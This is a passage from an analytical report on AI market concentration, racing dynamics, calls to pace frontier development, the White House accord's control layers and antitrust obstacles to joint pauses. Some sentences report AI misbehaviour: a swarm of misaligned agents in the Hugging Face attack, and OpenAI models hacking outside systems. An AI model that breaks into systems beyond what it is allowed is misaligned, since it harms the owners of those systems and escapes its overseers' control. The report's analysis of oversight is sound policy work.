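Market share was hardly more or less concentrated among AI developers after two years, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share and Anthropic more than tripled its own. A few companies dominated throughout, but the leader's position wasn't secure. These figures cover only businesses, and shares among people who use AI at home may be very different.

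The result also depends on which companies count as competitors. Goldstein and Salib count three or four developers at the very front, but they argue that models six months behind belong to the same market. The number near the front can also change quickly. In early June 2026, only two companies had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index, but by mid-July six did.

Nvidia's dominance in chips was far greater. The 98 percent figure overstates it somewhat because it leaves out the processors that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Cloud computing looks much less concentrated, but the market for very large groups of AI chips is narrower than the overall cloud market and extremely expensive to enter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, while demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster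 than the capacity to produce it. Companies that own this capacity can decide which developers get to grow when it is short.

Market shares also don't show who owns stakes in whom. Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each therefore gains from the success of two developers that the index counts as independent rivals.

### What a history of short leads cannot show

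Rankings compare released models, so they partly measure how long companies wait before release. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but the first finished its model five months before release and the second finished one month before. The ranking would show a tie, although the first company is four months ahead.

Rankings can show a lead late when a company withholds a model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Epoch's database lists an early version of it without a score. If that version was as capable as Claude Fable 5, released that June, then Anthropic took the lead about two months before the rankings showed it. OpenAI has also withheld models, so the actual gap between the two companies could be larger or smaller than the rankings show.

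The record is also short. First place passed from one company to another nine times up to June 2026. If each lead had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent, there would still be a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) that all nine would end. The history makes it unlikely that most leads become permanent, but it doesn't rule out that one in ten will.

Most of these leads also date from years when people did most AI research. Followers could hire those people, read their papers and buy similar chips. If AI systems take over the research and their owner keeps the best ones private, followers lose some of these ways to catch up. The usual three-month lag could then matter much more, as it does in Gan's scenario.

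Progress may already be getting faster. Globaia, using Epoch's method, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, compared with a best score of about 162 in Epoch's own data in early August. At the earlier pace, that rise would have taken around ten months. However, the two sets of scores may not be exactly comparable, and one jump is not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic also still had close competition, since OpenAI had the second-ranked model on the Intelligence Index about a week later.

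### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

Some observations would distinguish a lasting lead from an ordinary one. The table compares them with the situation in 2026.

| Sign | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rivals take longer to match each new leader, several times in a row | About three months for most leaders since late 2024 |
| A company's internal models pull further ahead of anything its rivals have | Unknown, though Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back |
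| A fixed level of capability stops getting cheaper | Prices fell sharply in July |
| Rich competitors stop trying to lead | Microsoft and Amazon say they are content for others to lead, but both are still building models |
| The leader stops rivals from using its models for AI research | Anthropic tried hidden restrictions in June and withdrew them |
| The leader controls chips or computing power that rivals can't replace | Developers still depend on chip makers and cloud companies that supply several of them |

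None of these signs would be enough alone. GPT-4's lead lasted almost a year and then ended, so one long lead proves little. A growing gap in test scores is also a poor warning sign, since faster progress alone can widen it. It would be more worrying if followers were falling more months behind, especially if the leader was using its unreleased models to do most of its research.

Public rankings would show this late or not at all. The company might even drop to second place in the rankings if it stopped releasing its best models. Outside evaluators could see it sooner if they compared several companies' internal models on the same research tasks and published how the gaps changed.

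## What insiders and experts say, and what companies have agreed to

People inside AI companies know more about unreleased models and the pressure to hurry than any public ranking can show. Some were writing about a race and a monopoly before OpenAI had a product to sell, and in 2026 many began asking for help slowing down.

### What OpenAI's founders feared and promised

OpenAI began partly as an attempt to prevent a monopoly. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

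By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared each other. They needed more money than a nonprofit could easily raise, and Musk wanted control of the company they were planning. In September Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, warned Musk that he could "end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever wrote that they all worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to put Musk in a position to create one. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018.

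The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They were private when written, so the fear of one person controlling AGI was not just marketing. But Musk and his cofounders were bargaining over control of OpenAI, and each had a reason to portray the others as hungry for power. Their distrust also added to the race. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each new company made it less likely that one person would control AGI, but also increased the competition to build it.

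In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a promise like this would make the race safer if rivals believed it, because OpenAI would have less to lose from coming second.

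In December 2026 OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer. That doesn't prove it broke its promise to stop competing, because OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are to AGI. The clause suits a race with one clear leader, but gives no way to decide which company should stop when several are a few months apart and all think they may be close. According to the charter, OpenAI also had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence its effects, which is a reason to keep racing until the condition for stopping has unmistakably been met.

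### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

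John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter partly to establish common knowledge, so that everyone knows everyone else sees the possible need to coordinate. This can matter a great deal in a stag hunt, where each player gains from cooperating only if the others do too. But the signatories selected themselves, so the letter doesn't establish what a typical employee thinks.

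*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that he said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

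1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the objection to a pause that safety researchers need more capable models to study, since in his view they now have them.

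Berkowitz reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed too, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competitors, so it has more to gain from a fast race than any one of them does.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Amodei named five principles, and Parekh describes what each would involve:

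- **Risk assessments** whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, not only before release.
- **Testing** by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release or a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators** inside the companies, on the model of bank supervisors.
- **A speed limit** of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
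- **Capability thresholds** that stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards have not kept up.

The speed limit is the most direct attempt to restrain recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the last. A 90-day wait would double the cycle to 180 days if the company made no progress while waiting. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, the cycle would still take 100 days, so the wait would matter more as research got faster. In practice, the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. It might also avoid the limit by improving its models in many small steps, depending on how the law defined "significantly".

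Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into greater capabilities. In the example above, a 14-day wait would still allow a new model every 24 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, assigned more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

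Altman and Brockman published their own essay hours after Amodei's. They called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, which developers would raise only as safeguards prove effective. But Parekh points out that they proposed no role for government, waiting period or means of enforcement. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Google DeepMind also called for strict limits that day.

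### Why no company wants to slow down alone

The July signatories blamed competitive pressure. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, in which going slower would help but nobody is willing to stop alone. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had argued that a pause by one company would let less cautious developers catch up, as Anthropic's safety policy already warned, and would change which company led without giving society a way to decide what to do next. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its main competitors verifiably did the same.

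In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead suggests that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep developing advanced AI. At most one lab can be right about this. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

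Companies do sometimes delay for short periods on their own. Anthropic's six-week delay does not depend on what competitors do, and Parekh reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September. Rivals have recently needed about three months to match an important new model, so a leader that delays six weeks could lose almost half its lead. The claim that no company will slow down alone is more plausible for a slowdown of a year or two, which Amodei thinks safety research could use and which no company has tried.

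### What 272 experts think

People outside the companies know less about them but usually have less money at stake. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and estimated how likely each level of harm was by late 2030.

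One of the risks, "competitive dynamics", was that a race among developers or states would lead them to release unsafe systems. Another, "power centralization", was that AI would concentrate power and resources in a few hands. The table gives the average estimates, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
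|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |

With practical precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 percent for only five of the 24 risks, including power centralization. Precautions cut the estimate by more than half for competitive dynamics but by only about two fifths for power centralization. One expert called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Of the whole panel, 23.5 percent chose power centralization as one of their three greatest concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks were chosen more often.

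These percentages are easy to misread. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large in 2005. Forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. "Power centralization" also covers growing inequality, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of the chance that one company gains a permanent monopoly. Saeri and colleagues described the practical precautions in only one sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

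The panel is also not fully independent of the theory it seems to confirm. Many of the study's co-authors took part as experts, and one co-author, The Anh Han, worked on the evolutionary model and the race experiments. An expert who has studied the prisoner's dilemma may expect companies to behave like its players. The study is good evidence that specialists take both fears seriously, but it adds little evidence about what companies do. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence how they reported the data.

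### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Brockman for OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

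1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the dangers of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

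The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord allows for later laws but creates no legal obligations or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan found that it would not slow the race.

Much of this was already common practice. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the top labs already had controls of the first kind, and that they did not always work. The fourth layer matters more, because it could get a warning past managers who don't want to hear it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems.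 But OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee with the power to halt a release, and such a committee helps only if warnings reach it and it is willing to act.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

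Sacks was much less pleased with Amodei's November plan and called it regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself instead of the public. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raised the suspicion that the companies want rules that "cement their market position and block new competitors".

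The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* bases the charge on an analogy with medicine. If the makers of original drugs could design the approval process for generics, they could make it too expensive for generics to reach the market. In this analogy, open-weight models are the generics. If a government could block any frontier model that failed a safety test, it might block many open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model or add safeguards once people have downloaded it.

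Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. They would require every company to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already has, and Anthropic can revise its voluntary steps if they hinder it. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earn far less than the employees they work alongside, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in it. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron. He thinks bank supervisors are effective because governments require them and can impose heavy fines.

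Karpf and Sacks both think the plan serves Anthropic, but they want opposite policies in its place. Sacks welcomed an accord that leaves safety to the companies, whereas Karpf wants governments to regulate the companies without letting them write the rules. In his November plan, Amodei moved towards Karpf's position by proposing that the government have the power to license testers and block training.

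Anthropic's defenders reply that its proposals restrain the leading companies. In a statement archived by The Code, someone speaking for Anthropic writes that it tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. They add that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. Lawfare likewise says Amodei has repeatedly stressed that regulation should spare small companies that aren't at the frontier.

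Two other parts of the plan are harder to explain as regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted comfortable regulation would normally ask for one national standard and protection from liability. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

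The effect on competition depends on the rule. Slower progress would narrow the leader's advantage. If pacing rules lengthened the time it takes capability to double from 3.6 months to 7.2, a leader 3.6 months ahead could handle tasks only 1.4 times as long as its rival's, instead of twice as long. Companies too far behind for the rules to apply could catch up even faster, but they would also have to slow down as they approached the frontier, so they could join the leaders more easily than overtake them. But audits and licences are a heavier burden for newcomers, so the charge of regulatory capture is stronger against those requirements than against limits on pace.

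### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American competition law is another obstacle to companies slowing down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds are illegal *per se*, meaning a court won't consider any justification. These include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

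Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on that model and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit.

| Form of pause | Legal position, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
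| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies formally agree to pause together | High risk that a court will treat the agreement as illegal *per se* |
| A law requires companies to stop at certain levels of capability | The problem largely disappears |

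For a pause to work, companies would need firm promises, ways to check on each other and consequences for cheating. These also make a pause legally dangerous, because they are all evidence of an agreement. OpenAI's charter could run into the same problem, since under it OpenAI would make agreements with the rival it would stop competing with.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might see AI differently, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who took no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have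 to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust liability may deter labs even from joint safety testing.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could explain when they would judge a safety pause by the rule of reason, although state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead thinks a law from Congress would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. He doesn't want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

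The law also gives companies an innocent reason to ask for regulation. Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company would have to ask the government for help whether it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down or wanted to protect its lead, so we can't infer its motive from the request alone.

### What insiders know and what they leave out

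Insiders can report firsthand how much pressure they feel and how much of their research AI now does. Employees of competing companies agree about both, which makes their reports somewhat more credible because they rarely agree on much else. They don't know firsthand what rivals would do if their own company slowed down, and their estimates of the danger depend on theory and judgement, like everyone else's.

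AI companies also have a great deal to gain if their warnings are believed, because a company that describes its product as dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's June essay was "a genuine call to slow down". Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, while setting out a path to a value above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

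Actions that cost companies money are better evidence than their statements. Karpf pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and the company sold its shares two months later. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, saying the company first had to be able to "make confident safety decisions", though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its plans, even though its six-week delay looked expensive. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the fear that shareholders will punish any company that slows down.

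Insiders now talk much more about losing control of AI than about one company gaining too much control. The July statement does not mention monopoly, and none of Amodei's five principles or the accord's four layers addresses it. In 2017 OpenAI's founders worried about a dictatorship run by a competitor or by one of themselves. The people best placed to know whether a lead is becoming permanent are employed by the companies that might hold it, and they have little reason to raise the subject.
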